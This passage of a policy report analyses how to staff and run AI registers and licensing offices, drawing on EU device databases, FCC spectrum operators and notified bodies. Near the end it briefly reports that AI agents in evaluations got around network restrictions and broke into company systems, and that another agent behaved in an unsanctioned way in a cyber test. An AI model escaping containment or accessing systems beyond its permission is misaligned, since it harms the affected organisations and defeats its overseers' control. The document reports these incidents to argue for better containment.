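The main reason was the lack of technical standards. For example, the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify how to measure it for a program that ranks job applicants. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such requirements into methods firms can follow, and firms that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. White & Case says many of the standards and other support tools are behind schedule. Without them, each provider would have to guess what the authorities will accept. Late standards also hold up the database, because providers of high-risk systems have to attach a declaration of conformity to each system's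 entry.

Device makers have had the same problem. By October 2025, more than eight years after the EU adopted its two laws, only 38 harmonised standards were available under them.

### All at once or one module at a time

Suppose each of six modules has an 80 percent chance of being ready on the planned date, and the chances are independent. The chance that all six will be ready on time is only 26 percent (0.8⁶). If a law can take effect only when the whole system is ready, its start date depends on the slowest module.

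A single launch does have advantages. Companies change their procedures once, and officials can link a product to its maker and its accidents from the first day. Modules released separately must also come out in a workable order. A manufacturer needs a registration number from the Actors module before it can enter a device, and an incident report has to refer to a device. An AI register would similarly need to record developers first, then models and versions, then incidents.

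EUDAMED's easiest modules were essentially lists. The clinical studies module is meant to let several countries assess one application together, so its developers had to build a procedure that many authorities depend on. Software for approving AI releases would be more like that module than a list. Legislators who want both a register and a licence should expect the register to be ready years earlier and not make one wait for the other.

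Guha and colleagues would begin with incident reporting, yet EUDAMED's incident module was one of the last modules. The software was late, but companies kept reporting through national channels, which stayed open. An AI office could start taking reports with a web form, a telephone number and someone on duty.

### A date or a declaration

Legislators also have to decide what starts the duty to file. In the EU's Omnibus, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start after it had declared that standards and other help were available, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the declaration and kept the dates.

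| What starts the duty | What happens if the database is late | Who bears most of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Firms must file in a system that doesn't work, unless legislators change the date | Firms |
| A declaration that the system works | The duty waits, possibly for years | The public |
| A declaration, but no later than a fixed date | The duty waits until that date | The public first, then firms |
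| A fixed date, with a simple form as a fallback | Firms use the form, and staff copy the entries later | The office |

Waiting for a declaration spared device makers from having to use a broken system. But the Commission both built the system and decided when the duty began, and it could miss its target without any company breaking the law. The AI Act, by contrast, sets fixed dates. If the database isn't open on 2 December 2027, a provider that wants to sell a new high-risk system will have nowhere to register it.

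For a register of frontier models, the best approach seems to be a fixed start date, with a simple fallback if the software is late. Five developers releasing 60 versions a year could send their filings by encrypted email, and one clerk could keep the list in a spreadsheet until the software was ready. Email and a spreadsheet would not work for millions of AI agents, so the duty to register agents should wait for a tested system, with a latest start date set in law.

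### Seeing a delay coming

The weak points in EUDAMED were visible early. RAPS's *EC details plan for Eudamed and medical device nomenclature* noted that new official documents suggested the project was on schedule, although the Commission's rolling plan raised doubts about the clinical studies module. Citeline's *Eudamed* quoted that plan's warning that the clinical and market surveillance modules might be "partly or not at all available" on time. When the target was 2022, the trade press named the same two modules again. An overall progress report can hide problems with individual modules, so legislators should ask for a separate date for each one.

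The project also missed an intermediate deadline before it missed the legal one. MedTech Europe's *The development of the Eudamed database reached a major milestone* describes a plan to have every module ready for audit by September 2019. The Commission announced the first postponement the next month. Even if the project had met the September deadline, it would have had only about six months for the audit, any repairs and the legal notice. In 2025, the step from the auditors' report to the notice took five months by itself, for only four modules.

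A third sign is that the expected completion date slips as fast as time passes. In January 2024 the Commission expected to complete the vigilance module by the middle of that year. Twenty-three months later it expected to declare the module ready in the third quarter of 2026, a delay of about 27 months.

Outside tests can check such forecasts cheaply. In 2023 HaDEA, the EU agency that manages many health contracts, paid €74,990 for a four-month study of how far EUDAMED met its specifications, less than 1 percent of the project's spending that year. An AI office could commission such a test every six months and send the results directly to the legislature.

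The AI Act's preamble calls for an independent audit of the AI database. If the Commission again takes five months between the auditors' report and its declaration, and gives AI providers the same six months' notice that device makers had, the auditors would have to report by early January 2027 for the database to be ready on 2 December.

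## Running the service in-house or through approved private operators

The European Commission built EUDAMED itself and opened it years late. A regulator can instead approve private companies to run a service under its rules, as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has done in several radio bands since the 1990s. In one band, these companies now manage more than 440,000 devices. In another, all the companies left, and at times nobody ran a working system.

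### Asking a database for a channel

TV stations leave some channels unused in most places. In 2008 the FCC opened these "white spaces" to unlicensed devices, such as radios that carry rural broadband. The devices must not interfere with TV stations or the licensed wireless microphones that news crews and sports leagues use.

Before transmitting, a device checks one of the approved companies' databases for the channels free at its location and the power it may use on each. At first, a device had to check again only once a day, and if it couldn't reach a database, it could keep transmitting until 11:59 pm the next day. A news crew that needed a channel at once therefore couldn't rely on these rules to clear one.

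In 2015 the FCC ordered the databases to alert nearby devices within minutes of an urgent microphone registration. Google, which ran one of the databases, objected that constant contact would drain device batteries. Broadcasters doubted that devices behind a firewall would get the message. By the December 2016 deadline, no manufacturer had an approved device that could comply, so the FCC kept waiving the rule. The FCC's *Second Order on Reconsideration, Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, and Order* (2022) dropped the rule. Most devices now have to check a database every hour and stop transmitting after two failed checks.

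In January 2011 the FCC conditionally chose nine companies to run whitespace databases, and each company then had to pass a test. According to CommLawBlog's *LStelcom joins the ranks of approved whitespace database administrators* (2014), Spectrum Bridge took 14 weeks from the start of testing to approval, and LStelcom took more than 15 months. By October 2014 only five companies had approval.

The operators had few customers. About 550 devices were registered in March 2015, and fewer than 1,000 in January 2022. At $2 a month each, 1,000 devices would bring in $24,000 a year for all the operators together, which would not cover one engineer's salary.

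### False entries

In March 2015 the National Association of Broadcasters asked the FCC to suspend the databases. Its *Emergency Motion for Suspension of Operations and Petition for Rulemaking* (2015) lists device owners called "John Doe" and "Sue Q. Public", a telephone number made up almost entirely of nines, and devices supposedly located in Ecuador and in the Atlantic Ocean. In one review, more than a third of the registrations had a false or highly doubtful location. Two databases listed 558 devices on a day when a third listed 621, although the operators had to reconcile their records daily.

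An industry group, the Wireless Innovation Alliance, replied that the disputed records were test entries for nonexistent equipment and that no broadcaster had suffered interference (Telecompetitor). Some of the records plausibly were test entries, since more than 80 had "Meld test" as the contact name. But if the alliance was right, the operators had mixed tests with real records, and there were even fewer real devices than the recorded totals.

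The rules had let a "professional installer" enter a device's location but did not define who qualified as one, and one manufacturer posted its installer's manual online for anyone to follow. Four years after the petition, the FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Devices* (2019) required new fixed devices to find and report their own position, for example by GPS.

The FCC refused, however, to make the operators verify email addresses and telephone numbers. It thought verification would cost too much and delay service, and said that operators already rejected obvious errors. The cost argument is weak for a register this small, because one person making ten-minute calls could have phoned the owners of 1,000 devices in about 170 hours.

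An AI register could likewise take a model's version number straight from the developer's servers, but someone would still have to check the names and contact details. The law should make the operator responsible for those checks from the start.

### When the operators left

Companies had applied to run databases because they expected white space devices to become a large consumer market. Mark Brunner of the microphone maker Shure said there were "more white-space devices in PowerPoint presentations than in people's hands". Sports Video Group's *White Space Databases Fail To Keep Wireless Microphones Safe* (2019) reports that the operators, including Google, Key Bridge, LStelcom and Spectrum Bridge, left in 2017 and 2018 when their five-year terms ended.

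The timing was especially bad because the FCC was moving many TV stations to new channels. Sennheiser, another microphone maker, told the FCC that for certain periods every approved database's website had been offline, so microphone users could neither register nor look up free channels. The FCC's own search tool still showed the old channels. The microphone makers were opposing Microsoft's request for wider use of white spaces at the time, so they had a reason to stress the breakdown.

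In September 2018 the FCC approved Nominet, the company that manages Britain's internet domain names, to run a white spaces database. The National Football League's frequency coordinator found that he could not register a stadium by its corners on the TV channels, as FCC rules allowed, and had to apply for several circles at each venue instead. The NAB found errors in Nominet's records and asked the FCC to withdraw its approval. Nominet corrected the errors, which it blamed on problems importing data from the FCC's new licensing system. The FCC ruled that errors corrected immediately were no reason to remove an operator, according to TV Tech's *FCC Denies NAB Petition to Revoke White Spaces Database Administrator*. Because the earlier operators were gone, removing Nominet might have left no database.

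Later handovers went better. Nominet passed its database to RED Technologies in 2020, and RED passed it to Emergent Solutions, a Canadian company, in 2026. The rules let a departing operator sell its database along with the list of registered devices and the web addresses that devices use to reach the database. Devices may also use any approved database they can communicate with. The FCC therefore expected no change for equipment or the public (*Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Transfer of Ownership and Administration*, 2026).

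### A band with paying users

The FCC applied a more elaborate version of the same idea to the 3.5 GHz band, which US Navy radars use. Companies have been able to share the band at full commercial scale since 2020. Some hold priority licences, for which bidders offered $4.6 billion, and others use the remaining capacity for free.

Private companies run the automated systems that divide up the band. A white space database only lists free channels, while these systems also decide between competing users. When sensors detect a radar, the system signals nearby devices to stop transmitting, change frequency or reduce power, and they must do so within 60 seconds.

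Approval took much longer than for the white space databases. The FCC adopted the rules in 2015 and certified the first four operators in January 2020. A laboratory of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's frequencies, tested the systems first. It ran more than 1,000 tests on the system of one operator, Federated Wireless, according to Fierce Network's *Federated Wireless submits report card to hasten final approval for CBRS*. A 30-day trial with real customers followed, as described in RCR Wireless News' *FCC gives CBRS the nod for full commercial deployment*. An operator that changes its system may have to submit it for more tests, and the FCC can revoke its certification at any time.

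The FCC also closed the installer loophole by requiring installers to be trained and certified. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Inside the CBRS Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 5,900 certified installers and 21 accredited test laboratories.

NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2024) found 400,403 active devices in July 2024, up from about 130,000 in April 2021. A report commissioned by supporters of the band puts the figure at more than 442,000 in 2026. The 3.5 GHz band suits private factory networks as well as rural broadband, and companies had paid for priority rights they wanted to use, so better testing can't be the main reason CBRS attracted more devices than white spaces.

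Even so, operators have left. Of the eight the FCC had approved by March 2026, only six were still running (*Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce Certification Renewal*, FCC 2026). CommScope closed its service in May 2022 after giving customers 60 days' notice and recommending that they move to Google (*Discontinuation of CBRS SAS*, CommScope 2022). In June 2026 Google announced that it would close its service too, so any customers who followed CommScope's recommendation and stayed with Google must move again by June 2027. Michael Calabrese, who worked with Google on the original plan for the band, said the company had surely known the service would not be very profitable, especially with several operators competing (*Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*, Neenan 2026).

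Most customers now use Federated Wireless. Fierce Network's *Google exits CBRS SAS administration business* puts Federated's share at about 83 percent and its total at 397,034 devices. That total would be 90 percent of the supporters' count of 442,000, so the figures don't quite match. At either share, the FCC would find it very hard to revoke Federated's certification, although FCC rules allow it.

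### Private landlords for the guard bands

In 2000 the FCC gave private companies the job of managing guard bands, narrow strips of spectrum at 700 MHz that it had set aside to keep commercial networks from interfering with police and fire radios. It auctioned them to "guard band managers", a new kind of licence holder that would lease the frequencies to other users for profit and prevent interference (FCC). Bidders paid about $540 million for 104 licences.

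Three companies held 94 of the guard band licences, according to Urgent Communications' *Guard band breakdown*. Access Spectrum held 21 and offered to lease out all the spectrum it had bought. Nextel, a mobile phone company, held 39 and wanted to trade them for better frequencies elsewhere. Pegasus Communications held 34, and according to Urgent Communications' *700 MHz Guard Band managers soon to reveal progress*, it had no discernible plans for them.

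Nextel got its trade and returned the licences. In 2007 the FCC redrew the band and moved the remaining holders to its ordinary leasing rules, which ended the special manager role after seven years.

The guard bands were hard to lease because the FCC had banned cellular networks from them, which ruled out the largest group of possible tenants. But the auction also picked the wrong managers, because it gave the licences to whoever valued the frequencies most, and a company might value them as something to trade. An AI office that chose evaluators by the lowest bid would make a similar mistake, since the cheapest bidder may be the one planning the least thorough evaluations.

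### Clearinghouses with an end date

The FCC's private operators did better when they had a limited job with a known end. In the mid-1990s phone companies bought frequencies that utilities, railways and police forces were using for microwave links between towers, and the phone companies had to pay to move these links. One link could block several phone companies, so the first to pay for moving it would also have benefited the others.

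In 1996 the FCC adopted a formula for sharing the cost and approved two industry associations to apply it. A later company that benefited owed

R = (C ÷ N) × (120 − T) ÷ 120

where C is the cost of moving the link, N is the number of companies that have benefited so far, including the new one, and T is the number of months since the first company earned the right to repayment. If the first company spent $200,000 and another arrived after 24 months, the newcomer owed half the cost, reduced by a fifth, or $80,000. A third company arriving after 60 months owed $33,333. The rules limited C to $250,000 per link, plus $150,000 if the move needed a new tower, and a simple distance test decided who had benefited.

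The clearinghouses needed to know only where the links were, what they had cost to move, and when each phone company had started operating nearby. The scheme ended in April 2005, on a date fixed in advance. In 2006 the FCC approved two clearinghouses for a similar move in another band, which suggests that it was satisfied with how clearinghouses had worked the first time.

The C-band was a much larger job. In 2020 the FCC decided to move satellite services out of part of the band to make room for 5G, and phone companies then bid $81 billion for the cleared frequencies. The winners also had to pay for the move, which the FCC estimated would cost $3.3–5.2 billion. A committee of nine organisations from the satellite, broadcasting, cable and wireless industries chose a team led by the accounting firm CohnReznick to run the clearinghouse, which checks claims for moving costs and bills the phone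 companies.

The satellite operators cleared the band in 2023, months before the final deadline, mostly because the FCC offered bonuses of up to $9.7 billion for meeting its dates. The clearinghouse helped by letting both sides carry on with the move while a neutral party examined the bills.

Neither scheme had to attract users, because every company that owed money held a licence it wanted to keep. The operators also did not need a growing market to stay in business. The clearinghouses worked with invoices and dates, which are much easier to check than the safety of an AI model.

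AI developers could split some of their costs this way. If one developer spent $40 million on a test for a dangerous ability and an AI office then required every developer to run it, the others could have to repay part of the cost under a formula like the FCC's. Developers would then be less tempted to wait for someone else to build the test.

### Notified bodies

The EU uses private inspectors more widely than the FCC does. These inspectors, called notified bodies, have checked medical devices and machinery for decades, and the AI Act gives them a limited role. Most providers of high-risk systems in sensitive fields check their own systems. The Act requires outside checks mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose makers have not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, and for AI in products that already need an outside check. Because the standards are late, more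 biometric systems may need outside checks than legislators expected.

Approving the inspectors, which the EU calls notified bodies, takes time too. EU governments had until August 2025 to name the authorities that approve them under the AI Act, and many missed the date. A shortage developed under the EU's 2017 medical device law, which required every existing notified body to apply again under stricter rules. The first approval came in January 2019, 20 months after the law entered into force. By May 2021, when the main rules took effect, only about 20 had approval, compared with more than 50 under the old rules.

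By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for certificates under the new law, and the private inspectors, called notified bodies, had issued 1,990. Officials feared that hospitals would lose devices whose old certificates were about to expire, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Using private inspectors instead of government staff had not shortened the queue.

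The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which creates a conflict of interest. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, which made breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV's inspectors announced their visits, and the company hid the silicone before they came. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits. The new device law requires at least one surprise visit every five years.

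### Private evaluators and regulatory markets

Several proposals would give private organisations a larger role in regulating AI than notified bodies have. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed its targets.

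Private regulators are attractive because they could pay salaries closer to those of AI companies and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Competition would reward those that found cheaper ways to make systems safe.

Competition among regulators could also reward leniency, as it did when the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a friendlier regulator. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to catch this by measuring results, which works for common accidents but not for rare disasters. If the target is one catastrophe a year for every 1,000 models in use, a regulator whose models cause catastrophes at ten times that rate would still have a 37 percent chance of a clean record after overseeing ten models for ten years. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would require its own experts.

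The July version of the FRONTIER Act, with its licensed verifiers, is more modest because the government would keep rule-making and emergency powers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have rewarded developers certified by a private body with a defence against some lawsuits. That would have made a lenient certificate even more valuable, because a developer could have used it in court.

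A randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to keep paid inspectors honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied several hundred factories there, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent re-checks found that 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

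An evaluation of a frontier model is harder to re-check than a smokestack reading, but an AI office could still assign the evaluators, pay them from an industry levy and repeat some of their tests. Developers could then no longer seek out the evaluator that understood their systems best, which is part of the appeal of a market. That loss seems worth accepting for tests that decide whether a developer may release a model.

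### Too few customers

A market for AI evaluators would have even fewer customers than the white space databases had. If the law required five developers to each hire an evaluator for $5 million a year, the market would be worth $25 million a year. Three evaluators could share it, but if one won three of the five contracts, the other two would get $5 million each and have a strong reason to leave.

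Verifiers could sell other services to make up the difference, but they would probably sell them to the same developers they verify. This would create a conflict of interest like that of accountants who sell consulting to the companies they audit. The AI Act forbids notified bodies to do consulting that conflicts with their independence, but a ban on consulting also shrinks an already small market. The government could instead guarantee each verifier a minimum income for five years, which would use up some of the money it hoped to save.

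An AI office should also plan for departures when it writes the rules. The notice that customers received, or would receive, has varied a good deal:

| Operator | Notice of closing | What happens to the users |
|---|---|---|
| White space databases, 2017–18 | End of a five-year term | No working database at times |
| CommScope, 3.5 GHz | 60 days | Move to Google or another operator |
| Google, 3.5 GHz | 12 months | Export their data and choose another operator |
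| Notified body under the AI Act | At least a year, if planned | Certificates can last nine more months if another body takes responsibility |

A year's notice would be enough for an evaluator that tests each developer's models once or twice. It would help less if the evaluator had built its tests around one developer's systems and kept those tests secret. The contract should therefore give the government a copy of the tests and results. Developers would worry about leaks, so the copy would need the same protection as the developers' own filings.

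Some of the work, such as a register of AI agents, is easier to hand over. Private companies could run it as they run the white space databases, and each firm could choose which company to use. The office would need its own master copy, updated daily, to keep the records if a company closed and to prevent conflicting counts, such as 558 in one place and 621 in another. A register of five frontier developers, however, is too small to interest any company.

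The government should keep the decision to allow or stop a release, even if private evaluators supply most of the evidence. The FCC could let companies manage the 3.5 GHz band because it had written precise rules for protecting the radars and a federal laboratory could test whether each system followed them. Until AI evaluators have rules that precise, an approved company deciding on releases would be setting policy for its own paying customers.

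## Working out how many reviewers a licensing body needs

A government that decides for itself whether a developer may release a model needs enough qualified reviewers to decide on time. Otherwise a queue will form, like the one for medical device certificates in the EU. Legislators can estimate an AI office's workload before they pass a law, and the estimate also shows which assumptions matter most.

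### The calculation

The number of reviewers an office needs is

applications a year × hours per application ÷ working hours per person a year

Suppose the office receives 60 applications a year, each takes 1,200 hours to review, and a reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings. The work comes to 72,000 hours a year, which takes 48 reviewers. All three starting figures are assumptions. Five developers would file 60 applications a year if each trained two models a year and released six versions of each.

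The number of cases open at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the average review time. Sixty applications a year is about one every six days, so if a review takes 60 days, about ten are open at any moment, with roughly five reviewers on each.

Those 48 people have no spare time. If applications double to 120 a year and the staff stays the same, the office still finishes 60, so the backlog grows by 60 cases a year. After one year, a new applicant waits a year before anyone opens its file. Applications can also bunch together. If 20 arrive in the same week and the office can handle ten at once, half of the developers wait about 120 days for an answer.

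A 30-day limit would leave the total hours unchanged but require ten reviewers on each case instead of five. That works only if ten people can divide up the tests, but some tests can't start until the results of others are in.

The result also depends on what counts as an application. Only ten of the 60 versions are new models. If the other 50 are updates that need 300 hours each, the total falls to 27,000 hours and the office needs 18 reviewers. More than half of the budget could therefore depend on the criteria for a "substantially changed" model, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves to an official.

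### What the testing institutes' figures suggest

The 1,200 hours may be far too low. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It evaluated over 30 models in the two years from November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). At 15 models a year, 100 people working 1,500 hours each could spend 10,000 hours on each model.

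That is an upper limit, because the institute was smaller at first and its staff also do research and build tools. The hours per model depend on what share of their time went into evaluations, which has to be guessed.

| Share of technical staff time spent on evaluations | Hours per model | Reviewers for 60 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 400 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 200 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 100 |
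| 12% | 1,200 | 48 |

Forty-eight reviewers would be enough only if the British staff spent about an eighth of their time on evaluations, or if a licensing office could work much faster. It might work faster because it could reuse tests that others had built. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic, because models have outgrown many benchmarks within a year or two.

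The American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with five developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

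Published comparisons of the American centre's budget with the UK institute's differ because some include a federal loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's budget at almost six times the American centre's, and its staff at more than three times. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Congress appropriated $10 million, and Transformer and IFP add half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, for a total of $15 million.

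Besides money, the centre's staffing problems include leadership turnover. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST now doubles as acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hope the move brings it more money.

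The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press. NIST still lists later work from the centre on a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027.

### Costs the formula leaves out

Developers will contest some refusals, and the reviewers who know the case will have to prepare the evidence. The same specialists will also need to recheck released models, because users find new ways to get more out of them. If six decisions a year are appealed and each appeal takes 2,000 hours, the office needs eight more reviewers. Rechecking 60 released versions at 200 hours each takes another eight, which brings the total to 64.

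Some posts will always be empty. Reviewers who use secret tests need security clearance, which can take many months. If a fifth of the posts become vacant each year and each takes eight months to fill, the office needs 74 posts to keep 64 people at work. Hiring people on condition that they do unclassified work until their clearance comes through would shorten the time that posts stay empty.

IFP's cost model allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, which covers a $195,200 salary plus 80 percent for other costs. It adds 10 percent for further overheads, then 10 percent of the new total for contracts and 8 percent of it for computing. It also assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. With eight support staff, the 64 reviewers would cost about $33 million a year.

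The same rates give a rough idea of how many people each budget under discussion would pay for, including support staff.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | People |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Centre's present funding, including the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | 44 |
| $27 million | President's budget request for 2027 | 59 |
| $33 million | The worked example | 72 |
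| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all of the centre's existing tasks | 185 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 220 |

Only part of these budgets would pay for reviews, because the centre also writes standards and studies foreign models. Transformer reports that some House members wanted more than $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a procedural rule held them to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

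Computing costs could change all of these figures. In the worked example, IFP's 8 percent comes to about $2 million, or $37,000 per application. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK institute has since warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If each review used $500,000 of computing, the total computing cost would be $30 million and the whole budget would be about $60 million. Developers could provide the computing free, but the office would then need a way to check that it was testing the same model customers would get.

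Pay is a smaller expense than it looks. IFP uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, but says senior researchers would need more, which special hiring rules allow. Doubling the allowance for the ten most senior reviewers would add $3.5 million before overheads. Losing them would cost more if each replacement had to wait eight months for clearance.

The tests can also go wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. The UK AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its routine cyber tests, and has since tightened its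 security. A licensing office would need engineers to contain and monitor its tests, as well as people to interpret the results.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to set up a review programme. They were to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which results made a model a "covered frontier model".

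Developers could then ask the government whether a model was covered, give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. It is also subject to available appropriations, so it provided no new money.

A separate section orders the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, verify the flaws and prioritize repairs. This is close to the older sense of "clearinghouse", since it saves many companies from searching for the same flaw. Companies have more reason to join than developers have to submit a model, because their own software gets repaired.

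The length of the review was the most contested part. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If each model takes 1,200 hours to review, a 30-day review would need ten reviewers and a 14-day review about 21.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. He also said officials had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not "incremental version numbers of existing models" (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). That limit would greatly reduce the workload, but the published order contains no such exemption and leaves the threshold to the NSA.

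The departments finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in October, when Conner listed the open questions, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether a developer that takes part may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British institute, which depends on early access to American models.

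Large companies have read the framework, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A developer that can't see the threshold can't tell whether its next model will need a review. Congress can't estimate the number of applications, and therefore the budget, without knowing who has to apply. Publishing the general criteria while keeping the test questions secret would solve most of both problems.

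### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration restricted two models by a different route. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An export licence is permission to send a controlled product or technology abroad, and US rules also treat showing the technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. The restriction therefore covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Cyber Security News. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

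The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. The evidence that it exists comes from Anthropic's statement and from a US official who confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown describes the directive's legal basis as rules on military intelligence users, which the regulations tie to particular countries such as China and Russia. The firm's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls applying them to every foreign person in the world "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority.

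On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations seeking to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the requirement for everyone on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* gives the same dates.

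The Commerce Department would have struggled to process licences on this scale. If 10,000 foreign business customers had each needed a licence, and each application had taken ten hours, the work would have occupied 67 officials for a year. The number of customers and the hours per application are guesses, but the estimate illustrates why licensing each user takes much more work than licensing each model.

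OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, was also delayed. On 26 June OpenAI limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls worked as a threat, so developers now treat a voluntary review as compulsory. The think tank opposes the administration, but the sequence of events supports much of its case. GPT-5.6 also seems to be one of the incremental versions that Sacks said the order would leave alone.

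More testers would probably not have changed either decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company switched it off, but that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president debated the matter among themselves. Staffing calculations are useful only if the law also requires decision-makers to consider the test results.

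### Deadlines in the bills

The MONITOR Act would make developers wait for approval, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would mostly put the deadlines on the government. A provisional order restricting a model would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary of Commerce could renew it only with a new finding, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

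Keeping one dangerous model off the market for a year would therefore take a provisional order and four final ones. If each order took 600 hours, five such models would use 15,000 hours a year, the work of ten people. An office without those people might have to let a restriction lapse on a model that was still just as dangerous. The short deadlines do protect developers from restrictions that the government imposes and then forgets. Congress could keep that protection and reduce the workload by allowing longer renewals once a court had upheld the original finding.

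Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If recruiting a reviewer takes four months and clearance takes eight, the office would need its money and job descriptions ready within the first six months to have reviewers in place on time. Congress would therefore have to appropriate the money at about the same time as it passed the law.

### Is any office fast enough?

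Critics object that frontier AI moves too quickly for any licensing office. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* welcomes the cut from 90 days to 30 because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. A developer that finishes a new version every two months but waits three months for approval would always be selling an outdated one. AI also helps developers build the next model, so applications could increase faster than the office could hire reviewers.

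Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest making this problem visible by publishing how long a developer takes to build a system and how long anyone spends checking it. In their view, releasing models faster than people can check them is a choice forced by the race, not by a scientific limit. On that view, the office is meant to cause some delay. Banks and hospitals with early access can also use the wait to repair their systems before attackers get the same model. Frazier compares the executive order's review to a "kick the tires" period that Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had proposed earlier.

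Still, a delay that comes only from a queue protects nobody. Suppose a new version would earn its developer an extra $50 million a month. A two-month wait would cost the developer $100 million, enough to pay 285 reviewers for a year at IFP's rate. Developers would gain from a better-staffed office even if they paid for it, although extra staff can't shorten tests that have to run one after another.

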